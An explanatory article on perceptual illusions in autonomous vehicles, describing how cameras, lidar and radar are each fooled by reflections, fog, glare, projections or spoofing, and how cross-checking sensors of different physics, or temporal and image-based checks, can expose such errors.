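# Checking one kind of sensor against another to detect perceptual illusions in autonomous systems

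## What a perceptual illusion is for a machine

A driverless car, a delivery robot or a drone acts on sensor data about its surroundings. A perceptual illusion occurs when the data fit the system's model of the world well, but the world differs from that model. For example, a car's camera records a billboard with a photograph of a truck, and the car's software adds a truck to its list of obstacles. The image is sharp, and the software has done what its developers trained it to do. One way to catch such an error is to compare the camera's data with data from a sensor that works on different physical principles. Most research on the subject concerns automated driving, where engineers often put three kinds of sensor on one vehicle.

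### What the three sensors measure

Engineers call a kind of sensing a modality and define it by the physics it relies on. Camera, lidar and radar are three modalities. Two cameras are two sensors of the same modality.

A camera focuses light through a lens onto a chip, and a processor turns the chip's signals into an image. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, rank cameras as the richest source of information about what things are. But a flat image loses the third dimension, as *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) points out, so software has to estimate distance from clues such as apparent size or the difference between two views.

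A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres and hit something 30 metres away. Thousands of such measurements in different directions make up a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces the laser reached. The points give position and shape accurately, but not colour.

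A radar does something similar with radio waves, in cars usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and it also measures speed. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect). At 77 gigahertz, an approach at 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 5 kilohertz. The shift reveals only motion towards or away from the radar, so a car crossing at a right angle produces none. Radar works in the dark and performs well in bad weather, but it measures direction poorly. *CaRLi-V* (2025), a method for merging all three sensors, therefore takes positions from the lidar and uses them to look up speeds in the radar data. Some newer lidars also measure speed at each point, using the change in frequency of the returning light. *AevaScenes* (2026) is a dataset from sensors of this type.

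### From measurements to a list of objects

Perception software has to find objects in unlabelled pixels, points and radio echoes. It usually starts with a detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples. The detector marks the parts of an image or point cloud that resemble known objects and gives each a class, such as "pedestrian", and a box in space. Tracking software then matches the boxes from one moment to the next. For cameras and most lidars, the software also uses this matching to estimate speed because, according to *RaMOD* (2026), these sensors generally infer motion from changes over time, while radar measures it directly.

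*AevaScenes* includes a simple version of the process that uses no neural network. The software subtracts the car's own motion from the speed measured at each lidar point. It then groups neighbouring moving points into clusters, as seen from above, and estimates one velocity for each. A Kalman filter tracks the clusters over time by predicting where each object should be next and correcting the prediction with the new measurement. The method misses almost every pedestrian, because a person returns few points and often moves too slowly to pass the speed threshold.

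Perception software produces a list of objects. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how sensors turn the set of real objects *W* into raw data *S*(*W*), which the perception software turns into the list *P*(*S*(*W*)). Each entry has a class and up to nine numbers, three each for position, rotation and size. Tracking adds the speed. In a system with this design, the software that steers and brakes works from the list, so it treats a listed truck as real whether or not one is there.

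### The definition

*From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2024) describes an illusion as something an agent perceives as plausible but that does not correspond to reality. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) formalizes this idea and applies it to a robot that finds its position from the strength of three radio signals. The same terms can also describe the billboard example from driving.

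Suppose a car with one camera approaches a bend. A billboard beyond the bend, 80 metres from the car, shows a photograph of a truck at twice life size. The photographed truck fills as much of the camera image as a real truck would at 40 metres. The software estimates distance from apparent size alone, so it adds a truck at 40 metres to the car's object list, even though the road is empty.

The *intrinsic model* is the system's own model of the world, made up of *X*, *f* and *h*. *X* is the set of states the model can represent, such as "empty road" or "truck at 40 metres". In this example, the developers included vehicles in *X* but forgot pictures of vehicles. The function *f* gives the states that can follow each state. The sensor mapping *h* gives the observations each state could produce. For "truck at 40 metres", these are images that contain a truck of a certain size.

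The *information state*, written ι (iota), is the set of states the system treats as possible at a given moment. With each new image, the software keeps only those states that *f* allows and that *h* could have turned into this image. Here only "truck at 40 metres" remains. When the car has driven 10 metres, the billboard is 70 metres away and looks like a truck at 35. This is also consistent, because *f* allows trucks to move forward at half the car's speed.

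An information state is *plausible* if at least one state in *X* fits it. If none does, the system has data that its model cannot explain. The car's information state is plausible because a truck would explain the image.

The *extrinsic model* describes the same scene from outside, as an all-knowing observer would. Its states, written ω (omega), include the billboard. The car has no access to this description, and theorists need it only to define error. The *correspondence relation* pairs each ω with the state in *X* that correctly describes it. For example, it pairs the ω that includes the billboard with "empty road".

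The pair (ι, ω) belongs to the *reality relation* if ι contains a state that corresponds to ω. The pair is an illusion if ι is plausible but the pair is not in the relation. The only state in ι is "truck at 40 metres", which does not correspond to a road with a billboard beside it, so the car has an illusion.

Under this definition, a system has an illusion only if it has ruled out the truth. If the software had kept both "truck at 40 metres" and "empty road" in ι, the car would have been unsure but not under an illusion, because the truth was still among the possibilities. Real detectors assign a probability to each finding instead of keeping a set of possibilities, so LaValle and colleagues suggest a threshold for what counts as possible. The choice of threshold then partly determines what counts as an illusion, which seems unavoidable.

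LaValle and colleagues also show that, at least for a single observation, an illusion can arise only when the sensor's output differs from what *h* predicts for the true state. If *h* predicted the output correctly for every real situation, the true state would always be among those that explain the data. For an empty road, the car's model predicts an image of an empty road, but the billboard produces an image of a truck.

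A perceptual illusion can be deliberate or accidental. In the simulations by Medici and colleagues, a deceiver adjusts the three radio signals until the robot's position estimate settles on its goal while the robot itself ends up somewhere else. A version of the robot that rejected sudden jumps in position lasted 64 steps instead of 31 but still went astray. A shadow that looks like a lane marking also meets the definition, which does not require a deceiver.

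### Noise, outages and faults

Sensor noise is random scatter. A lidar aimed at a wall 40 metres away may return 40.02 metres, then 39.97. Developers build this scatter into *h*, which allows a range of readings for each distance. The resulting estimate is slightly imprecise but includes the true distance. Fog and motion blur go further, degrading most of an image at once. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such damage with shadows, reflections and tyre marks, which are local, look natural and happen to resemble road markings. Unlike blur, a crisp shadow across the road gives no visible sign that anything is wrong.

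In an outage, a sensor stops sending data, perhaps because a cable has come loose. The car can't see on that side, but its software can detect this. An outage becomes an illusion only if the software treats missing data as an empty road.

Hardware faults are harder to separate from illusions, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, such as a dead pixel or a weakened laser. Cases like the billboard fall under a second standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, this standard uses "performance insufficiency" for a limit of what the technology can do and "triggering condition" for the circumstances that make the limit dangerous. According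 to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a separate standard is justified because such limits call for different remedies than faults do, but keeping the two frameworks consistent takes extra work. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both because both corrupt the perception system's output.

Faults can also cause illusions. If a knock turns a camera by a few degrees and the software still assumes the old angle, every object in the list shifts sideways, but the list remains plausible. The definition concerns the resulting belief, whatever its cause. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) take the same view of causes in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, though they prefer the word "hallucination". One of their examples is an insect on the lens of a rear camera, which software turned into a giant fly beside the car in its all-round view.

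### Four kinds of illusion

An illusion reaches the brakes through the object list, so it makes sense to sort illusions by what is wrong with the list.

| Kind | In the object list | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | A truck 40 metres ahead | A billboard with a picture of a truck |
| Missed object | Nothing | A pedestrian in dark clothes |
| Wrong place | A cyclist in the next lane | A cyclist in the car's own lane |
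| Wrong class | A pedestrian | A cyclist |

Researchers classify these errors differently. Nascimento and colleagues count a wrong class as a type of phantom. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) groups wrong size, orientation and speed as "misdetection", and uses "mislocalization" for a car that is wrong about its own position on the map. Speed errors fit best with position errors, since a system that misjudges an object's speed will predict the wrong position for it a second later. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) gives 3 metres per second as a typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian, and an error of that size can also lead to a wrong class if the software uses speed to help classify objects.

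*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates perception errors that make a safe situation look dangerous, which can cause needless braking, from those that make a dangerous situation look safe, after which the car may not brake at all. Phantoms are errors of the first kind, missed objects are errors of the second, and a wrong distance or speed can be either.

Simulations by Nascimento and colleagues suggest that phantom objects, like missed ones, can cause crashes. They had a simulated car cross a junction without traffic lights in front of five other vehicles 18,356 times, and in 9,661 of those runs they inserted errors directly into the information that the control software received. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, delayed data and a sideways rotation of every position each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors in the other vehicles' distance to the junction reduced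 the safety margin but did not significantly increase collisions. The researchers simulated only one junction and chose the size and frequency of the errors, so the results don't show how often real cars suffer such illusions.

### Human and machine illusions

People also have perceptual illusions, but often different ones from machines. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a captioning model that mistook two bears for "two sheep in a field" after someone had altered the image too slightly for a person to notice. People see some downhill roads as uphill. Traffic engineers slow drivers down with converging road markings, which make them feel they are going faster than they are but don't affect the speed reading from a wheel sensor.

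Yang and colleagues report that certain image classifiers, trained only on ordinary photographs, respond to classic illusions of brightness and size much as people do. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, explains why one should not count on this similarity. An illusion comes from a particular way of processing and from prior expectations, so two systems can make different errors on the same input. Ullman gave eight vision-language models well-known illusions that he had altered to remove the trick, such as two lines that look unequal because they are unequal. The three leading models of the time still reported most of them as illusions. Those models are long out of date, but Ullman's explanation does not depend on them. For a carmaker, his explanation means that a person reviewing camera footage cannot tell by eye which scenes will mislead the software.

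It can also be useful for a car to have two systems that go wrong in different ways. LaValle and colleagues observe that robots are generally hard to deceive because the readings from their several sensors must all fit one possible course of events. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that researchers misled by pressing a piece of cardboard against its contact sensor wherever they wanted a wall. The robot reported that it had finished the room after cleaning only part of it, although its depth sensor had measured walls further away.

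A cross-check uses such a discrepancy to test whether the reports of two kinds of sensor can both be true. If the camera data put a truck at 40 metres, a lidar should return points from that distance. If it returns none, at least one report is false, and the car's software can establish this without outside information about the scene.

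## How cameras, lidar and radar are each fooled

A second kind of sensor can expose an illusion only if the cause of the illusion does not affect it too. A photograph of a truck can fool a camera but does not change the travel time of a lidar's laser pulse, while fog weakens both the laser light and the light that reaches the camera. The physical cause of an illusion therefore matters as much as the error it produces in the object list.

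### Camera

A billboard photograph can fool a camera because a single image does not record distance. A life-size photograph of cyclists on the back of a van is harder to recognize as a photograph, because it moves with the traffic and tracking software classifies its motion as normal. Shop windows reflect real cars, and even a pair of cameras that estimates distance from two viewpoints will place a reflected car behind the glass.

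Glare, by contrast, comes from saturated pixels. Each pixel in a camera collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a limit. When the low sun or a headlight fills the pixels in part of the image, they all output the maximum value, and a pedestrian there leaves no trace. This causes an illusion if the car's software classifies the white patch as empty road.

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and scatter daylight into the camera's view, so distant objects fade into an even grey. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which an object keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so if visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 14 per cent. A detector trained mostly on clear images may miss the car.

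Glare and fog remove information from a camera's image, while shadows and tyre marks can add a false lane line. Lane-detection software looks for long, narrow strips that stand out from the asphalt, and repaired cracks can also have this shape. Sunlight through a railing can cast bright stripes on the road that resemble paint.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called LanEvil++ to measure how much visual disturbances affect lane detection. They chose the disturbances partly from American and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. They also considered how often each disturbance appears in driving data and in the failures of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The benchmark has four categories with 14 variants, each at five levels of severity.

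The researchers built 94 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, with clean versions for comparison, and changed one factor at a time. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on another 50,292, some clean and some with an illusion. Accuracy is the share of lane points that a detector places within 20 pixels of the right position, in an image 1,280 pixels wide. The F1 score counts whole lanes, treating a lane as correct only if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct. It combines precision (the share of reported lanes that are correct) and recall (the share of real lanes that the detector finds). The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over the seven detectors.

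| Category | Variants | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Street lights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, street lights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Zhang and colleagues name shadows as the most disruptive category. Shadows do lower accuracy the most, but reflections lower F1 slightly more. A pedestrian or a patch of glare hides the lane line, which can make the software miss it, while a tyre mark can make it report a line that doesn't exist.

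Over the whole benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49, but the loss of accuracy rose steeply with severity, from 2.51 points at the mildest level to 19.07 at the most severe. If all five levels counted equally, the average accuracy loss would be at least 5.8 points, so the published average must give more weight to the milder levels.

Illusions that only slightly reduce accuracy on images can also lead to large steering errors. In a second experiment, the researchers connected OpenPilot to the simulator and ran eight of the scenes five times each, starting 5 to 10 metres before the illusion. They counted a sideways deviation of more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds as a failure. Road damage, which had reduced the lane detectors' accuracy least, made the car exceed this limit in 92.31 per cent of frames, and tyre marks led it into a wall. LMDrive, a driving system built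 on a vision-language model, failed in 77.5 per cent of cases with illusions and 11.25 per cent without.

Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt four routes as a tabletop course for two small robot vehicles. Lamps cast shadows, and textured patches imitated road damage. A JetBot, which steered by camera at 0.2 metres per second, finished 32 of 40 runs without a collision on the clean course and 9 of 40 with illusions. For a larger vehicle that relied on vision-language models, the count fell from 23 to 4. This vehicle failed 17 runs even without illusions, so it is a poor guide to what a road vehicle would do.

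It is uncertain how far the simulated results carry over to real roads. A detector trained on the simulated images scored between 4.6 and 7.4 F1 points lower on three real datasets than versions trained on those datasets. The simulation is therefore fairly realistic, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its illusions may differ from real ones in texture and lighting. The researchers recovered part of the loss by mixing image regions that had misdirected a detector's attention into its training images, which raised accuracy by 4.23 points on average.

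### Lidar

A lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night and shadows do not register as paint. But it calculates distance from each pulse's travel time, assuming that the pulse went straight to a solid surface and straight back.

Glass violates this assumption. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of reflection when a laser beam meets a pane. Some light comes back from the glass itself, mainly if the beam hits it at a right angle. Some passes through and returns from an object behind the pane. Light can also bounce off the glass as from a mirror and hit an object on the lidar's own side. One of the lidars in the paper can be set to report the strongest return, the last return or two returns per pulse, so the same window may show up as a wall or disappear depending on the setting.

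Mirror reflection makes a lidar detect phantom objects. Suppose a pulse travels 10 metres to a shop window, bounces off and hits a parked car 6 metres from the glass. It returns along the same path, taking as long as it would to travel to an object 16 metres away and back. The lidar therefore places a point 16 metres away in the direction it sent the pulse, which is 6 metres behind the window. Many such points form a mirror image of the car inside the shop.

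Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost-FWL*, call these points ghosts and show that they lead detectors to report objects that are not there. The lidar may miss the glass itself at the same time. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) simulates both errors by assigning half of the points that hit a glossy wall to the wall and the other half to a mirrored copy of the scene. In buildings, ghosts can add "phantom" walls to a robot's map, which make the robot avoid open floor. *3DRef* (2024) notes that reflective surfaces are less common outdoors, where most automated cars operate, but remain a problem for delivery vehicles.

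More sensitive lidars produce more ghosts, according to Ikeda and colleagues. A detector that picks up faint echoes from distant objects also picks up faint echoes that have bounced off glass.

The researchers filter out ghosts by using more of the returning light. An ordinary lidar reports only the distance at which the echo peaks. Their system records how the echo's brightness changes over time, in up to 700 steps of about a nanosecond, which gives it a range of 105 metres. A neural network classifies the peaks as objects, glass, ghosts or noise, and software deletes the ghosts. This cut false detections caused by ghosts by a factor of up to 50. But commercial lidars typically do not output the full brightness curve. To label the training data, the researchers also needed a 3D map of each place showing where the real surfaces were, and a car on an unfamiliar street has no such map.

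Reflective road signs fool lidar by returning too much light. Their surface contains tiny glass beads or prisms that send light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. The echo can be hundreds of times as strong as one from ordinary paint, and some of it may spill into neighbouring parts of the lidar's detector. The lidar then reports points at the sign's distance in directions where there is only air. The sign appears wider than it is in the point cloud, and if it stands close to the road, the extra points may look like an obstacle in the lane.

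Fog also weakens lidar signals, because a pulse loses light on the way out and again on the way back. An object at distance *r* returns only exp(−2σ*r*) of the light it would return in clear air, where the extinction coefficient σ (sigma) describes how quickly the fog removes light. Possenti and colleagues use this law in a program that adds artificial fog to lidar recordings, along with the formula *V* = 3.912/σ, which relates σ to the visibility *V*. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away returns 2 per cent of the light it would return in clear air. They use visibility as a simple scale of severity and do not claim to predict the range of a real lidar, which also depends on its laser and detector.

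Fog droplets close to a lidar reflect its light, so it may record points where there is no solid object. If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, a point from the fog can replace one from a car farther away. The object list may then include an object that doesn't exist and omit the car.

Spray from a truck's tyres and exhaust that condenses in cold air are both denser than most fog and confined to a small space. The lidar points they produce form a compact cluster that moves with the traffic. This cluster looks more like a vehicle than surrounding fog does, so the car may brake for a cloud it could drive through.

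A lidar can miss dark objects because they return too little light to register. In clear air, the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of its distance, so a surface that reflects 5 per cent of the light returns as much from 50 metres as one that reflects 80 per cent returns from 200 metres. If a lidar can only just detect a white van at 200 metres, it may not detect a matt black car until the car is 50 metres away. A gap in the points from the road surface could reveal the black car, but Possenti and colleagues list wet asphalt as another cause of such gaps.

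### Radar

Radar avoids several of these problems because its waves are much longer. At 77 gigahertz, the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, far more than the width of a fog droplet, so fog hardly scatters the waves. But the longer waves also make more surfaces act as mirrors. A guard rail or the side of a lorry may not look like a mirror to a person, yet it is smooth on the scale of 4 millimetres.

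These surfaces produce ghosts much as glass does for lidar. Suppose another car is 30 metres ahead, and a guard rail runs parallel to the lane 4 metres to the left. Some of the radar's waves bounce off the rail to that car and return along the same path. The radar then reports a second car 31 metres away and 15 degrees to the left, behind the rail. If the real car is getting closer at 10 metres per second, the ghost approaches at 9.7, so its speed is plausible for a real car. Waves returning from the car ahead can also bounce off the front of the radar's own vehicle and make the round trip again, which produces a ghost at twice the distance with twice the closing speed.

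Bridges cause false obstacles because many car radars measure height poorly, and some do not measure it at all. From a radar half a metre above the road, a bridge 5 metres high and 100 metres away is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal. The radar receives a strong echo from straight ahead, which could equally come from a lorry across the lane. At 30 metres the angle is more than 8 degrees, but a car travelling at 25 metres per second will reach the bridge in little more than a second. Metal plates and drain covers pose a similar problem because metal reflects radio waves strongly. An object that the car could safely drive over may therefore produce an echo as strong as a much larger obstacle's.

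Engineers have often dealt with these false alarms by filtering out stationary objects. A car travelling at 25 metres per second approaches every stationary object straight ahead at that speed, so bridges, drain covers and broken-down lorries all produce the same Doppler shift. The filter discards their echoes as clutter (unwanted reflections from the surroundings) unless the software has previously tracked the object in motion. This prevents a lot of needless braking, but it can also remove the lorry. The error then occurs in the software, which misclassifies the lorry's echo even though the radar measured it correctly.

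Radar has other weaknesses. Possenti and colleagues report that water or dirt on its cover weakens the signal, echoes from rain and the road surface can obscure real objects, and transmissions from other radars can create false ones.

### Faults that look like illusions

In most of these examples, the sensor works as designed and something outside it causes the error. Possenti and colleagues call such causes environmental and distinguish them from four other categories:

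- **Hardware faults** come from worn or broken parts. As a lidar's laser ages, for example, it loses power, and distant objects disappear from the point cloud.
- **Calibration faults** include the knocked camera described earlier and wrong stored values for a lens. Vibration can also cause a slow drift, during which the car keeps working while its sensors agree less and less.
- **Software faults** arise inside the sensor's own program, before any neural network looks for objects. One example is a filter that discards valid echoes by mistake.
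- **Synergistic faults** combine several causes. A cracked camera lens may let in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light. Possenti and colleagues constructed these combinations from the single faults, so they are not a record of observed failures.

Different causes can produce the same error. A car may be missing from the lidar data because it is black, because the laser has aged or because a filter has removed its echo. If a radar detects the car, a cross-check finds the same discrepancy in all three cases. The first error ends when the black car is gone, but the other two will recur until someone repairs the sensor. Possenti and colleagues therefore recommend comparing modalities for calibration faults and checking timestamps and image sequences for many software faults.

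They also published a toolkit that adds artificial faults to recordings from *Boreas*, a driving dataset with camera, lidar and radar data. Of its 94 routines, 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The routines imitate environmental causes (34), hardware faults (26), software faults (16), calibration faults (9) and combinations of these (9). Faults that vary in strength come in four levels. The toolkit labels every altered image or scan with the cause, so that developers can test whether their software identifies it.

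Some of the artificial software faults meet the definition of an illusion particularly well. To simulate a crash in a camera's driver program, the toolkit repeats the last good image, which shows a plausible but outdated view of the road. Another routine delays camera or lidar data by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 20 metres.

The toolkit imitates the symptoms of faults without simulating their physics, and its severity levels are not calibrated against damaged sensors. A test with it can show which faults confuse a perception system, but not how often this would happen on the road. The taxonomy also leaves out deliberate deception, such as an image projected onto the road. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors.

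### Which sensor would contradict which

Data from one sensor can reveal another's illusion only if they are incompatible with the false belief. Being unaffected by the illusion is not enough. Radar does not detect painted lines, for instance, so it cannot mistake a tyre mark for one, but it also cannot show that a camera has done so. Lidar may be able to, because lane paint usually contains glass beads and returns more light than the asphalt around it.

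When glass reflects a car, a camera may show the mirrored car in the same direction as the lidar's ghost detection, so the two sensors can seem to confirm each other. Radar may help, depending on how that glass reflects radio waves.

The pairings below are based on the physical causes, not on test results. They apply when the second sensor covers the same area and the object is within its range.

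| Illusion | Sensor it fools | Likely to contradict it | May be fooled too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a truck taken for a truck | Camera | Lidar, radar | Other cameras that judge distance by size |
| Pedestrian hidden by glare | Camera | Lidar; radar less reliably, because people return weak echoes | Other cameras facing the same way |
| Car hidden by fog | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
| Shadow or tyre mark taken for a lane line | Camera | Lidar, if it records the strength of the echo | Other cameras |
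| Mirror image in glass taken for a car | Lidar | Radar, with some kinds of glass | Camera |
| Reflective sign that seems to extend into the lane | Lidar | Camera, radar | Other lidars of the same type |
| Fog, spray or exhaust taken for an obstacle | Lidar | Radar | Camera, if the cloud hides the road |
| Black car that returns too little light | Lidar | Radar; camera by day | Camera at night |
| Ghost car behind a guard rail | Radar | Camera, lidar | Other radars |
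| Bridge or metal plate taken for an obstacle | Radar | Camera, lidar | Other radars that measure height poorly |
| Stationary lorry filtered out as clutter | Radar | Camera, lidar | Other radars with the same filter |

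## Why one kind of sensor rarely exposes its own illusions

A billboard that fools one camera will usually fool a second camera beside it, and will fool the first again in the next image. Every sensor reduces a scene to a few measured quantities, so scenes that differ in other respects can produce the same reading. If two scenes produce exactly the same reading, software that receives only that reading cannot tell them apart, however well its developers trained it.

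### One image, many scenes

Suppose a car 1.5 metres high is parked 30 metres ahead of a camera. From tyres to roof, it fills an angle roughly equal to its height divided by its distance, which is 1.5/30 = 0.05 radian, or just under 3 degrees. A picture of the car that is 0.5 metres high and 10 metres from the camera fills the same angle (0.5/10 = 0.05 radian). If the print is good and the light is right, the camera records the same pixels for both.

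The image contains only the ratio of an object's height to its distance, and infinitely many combinations of height and distance give a ratio of 0.05. Software that assumes a typical car height of 1.5 metres calculates a distance of 1.5/0.05 = 30 metres, which is correct for the car but wrong by 20 metres for the picture.

A car 30 metres away and a picture of a car 10 metres away can produce the same camera image. Lidar can distinguish them by range without recognizing either, because a pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds from the car and after 67 from the picture. But lidar can return the same points from the picture as from another flat object of the same size at 10 metres, such as a blank board. Only the picture is consistent with both sensors' data, because the camera image rules out the blank board and the lidar range rules out the car.

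Two cameras together can also measure distance. If they are 30 centimetres apart, their lines of sight to an object differ by 0.01 radian when it is 30 metres away and by 0.03 radian when it is 10 metres away. A stereo pair could therefore expose this picture, but not a car reflected in a shop window.

Driving forward also gives a single camera a second viewpoint but, as with the truck on the billboard, the object's own motion could explain the change in size. After 5 metres, the picture fills 0.5/5 = 0.1 radian, while a parked car would fill only 1.5/25 = 0.06, so the software can rule out a parked car. But an oncoming car 15 metres away would also fill 0.1 radian. If the camera's own car took half a second to drive the 5 metres, the oncoming car would have covered 10 metres in that time, or 72 kilometres per hour. That is a normal speed on a country road, so a picture of the front of a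 car could still pass for a real one.

The argument holds strictly only if a picture and the object it shows produce identical readings. Real pictures often have a frame, a glossy surface or the wrong brightness, and a good camera may record these details even if the detector ignores them. A check that uses one kind of sensor can work if the data contain such a difference and the check is designed to find it.

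### The detector's own confidence

Most detectors give each object a score between 0 and 1, which they calculate from the image. If a car and a picture of a car produce the same image, they get the same score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

A well-calibrated detector can still repeat the same illusion with high confidence. A score of 0.99 is well calibrated if 99 out of 100 objects with that score are real. The hundredth might be a poster at a bus stop, and a car that passes it every morning may report the same false pedestrian each time with a score of 0.99.

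Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that a detector that misses a pedestrian may not produce even a doubtful candidate, in which case there is no score to check. They tested whether low confidence could at least serve as a warning, using only the lidar scans from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. For each scan, they took the detector's highest score and treated a low value as a sign that the detector had missed something.

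Yatbaz and colleagues measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen frame with an error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the highest confidence score in each frame gave 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They suggest this is probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one high score is more likely. The highest score in a frame is a crude measure, and a low score for a particular object can still be a useful hint about that object.

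### Looking for clues in the image

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested how commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS) respond to images of objects. They used a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's hardware (HW 2.5 and HW 3) and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver. Both the Tesla and the Mobileye treated images as real objects.

In one experiment, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it at 18 miles per hour (29 km/h). The car braked to 14 miles per hour. In another, a screen in the road played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye gave false notifications in response to a projected road sign and to signs in an advertisement.

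The Tesla that braked for the projected image of a pedestrian also had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. These sensors could have contradicted the camera, because a patch of light on asphalt has nothing solid to reflect radio or sound waves. Nassi and colleagues suspect that such systems prioritize the camera to avoid missing a pedestrian. Outsiders cannot see how Tesla's software weighed the data, but the result shows that a second kind of sensor helps only if the software uses it to check the first.

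The stop sign is a harder case because the screen was a flat, solid object, like a real sign. A range measurement would have fitted either one, so the difference had to be in the image.

Nassi and colleagues developed a check of this kind, called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. After a detector has found a road sign, four small neural networks examine different aspects of it:

- **Light:** The network receives the brightness of the sign. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
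- **Context:** The network receives the surroundings with the sign itself cut out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is a likely place and the sky is not.
- **Surface:** The network receives the sign in full colour and looks for a texture that signs don't have, such as bricks or leaves.
- **Depth:** The network receives the optical flow, which describes how far each part of the image has shifted since the previous frame. As the car moves, nearby things shift more than distant ones, while everything projected onto the same wall shifts together.

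A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four and classifies the sign as real or fake. In 90 per cent of cases, at least one of the four gave a different result from the others. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because an attacker who misleads one network may still fail to mislead the rest. Depth alone would not be enough to identify a fake road sign, because real signs are also flat.

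For training and testing, the researchers recorded real signs from a car at night and phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. GhostBusters identified 99.4 per cent of the phantoms in the test data without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task identified 97.6 per cent. Seven road-sign detectors accepted between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the phantoms on their own, but an average of less than 1 per cent when GhostBusters checked their detections.

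The check produced no false positives partly because the researchers chose a threshold at which it accepted every real sign. The test set contained 5,108 real and fake images. Even if all of them had been real, zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of about one rejected sign in 1,700. The test images also came from the same set of recordings as the training images, so it is uncertain how well the check would work on other roads.

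GhostBusters is evidence that a camera can expose some of its own illusions. But several of its clues apply only to projections, since a printed sign doesn't glow or take on the texture of a brick wall. During the day, sunlight would wash out most projections. The check also covers only road signs, so it would not have stopped the Tesla from braking for the projected pedestrian.

### Looking for clues over time

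In spoofing, an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal. A spoofed lidar can register points where there is only air, and a detector may take them for a car. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses the fact that solid objects do not normally appear out of nothing to detect such attacks.

The check by You and colleagues runs two neural networks side by side. One is an ordinary detector that works on the current lidar frame. The other receives only the previous 20 frames and predicts what the current one should contain. Its prediction is a map of the surroundings seen from above, divided into small cells, each labelled "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bike", "background" or "other". The software then places the detector's boxes on this map and counts the cells inside each box. If the detector reports a car but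 most of the cells in its box are background, the earlier frames don't support the detection, and the software flags the car as a possible fake.

The researchers inserted fake objects into 362 lidar frames from nuScenes, 5 to 8 metres in front of the car. Each fake appeared in one frame. They repeated the test with two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The table shows how many fakes fooled each detector and how many of those the check caught.

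| Fake object | Caught with PointPillars | Caught with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 348 of 353 (98.6%) | 343 of 349 (98.3%) |
| Pedestrian | 185 of 325 (56.9%) | 75 of 158 (47.5%) |
| Cyclist | 324 of 341 (95.0%) | 157 of 343 (45.8%) |

The check would probably flag many real cyclists too, which makes its 95 per cent figure for cyclists less impressive. In undisturbed frames, the prediction network labelled only about 1 per cent of the cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes as "bike". You et al. attribute the weak results for small objects to this network, so a better one might improve them.

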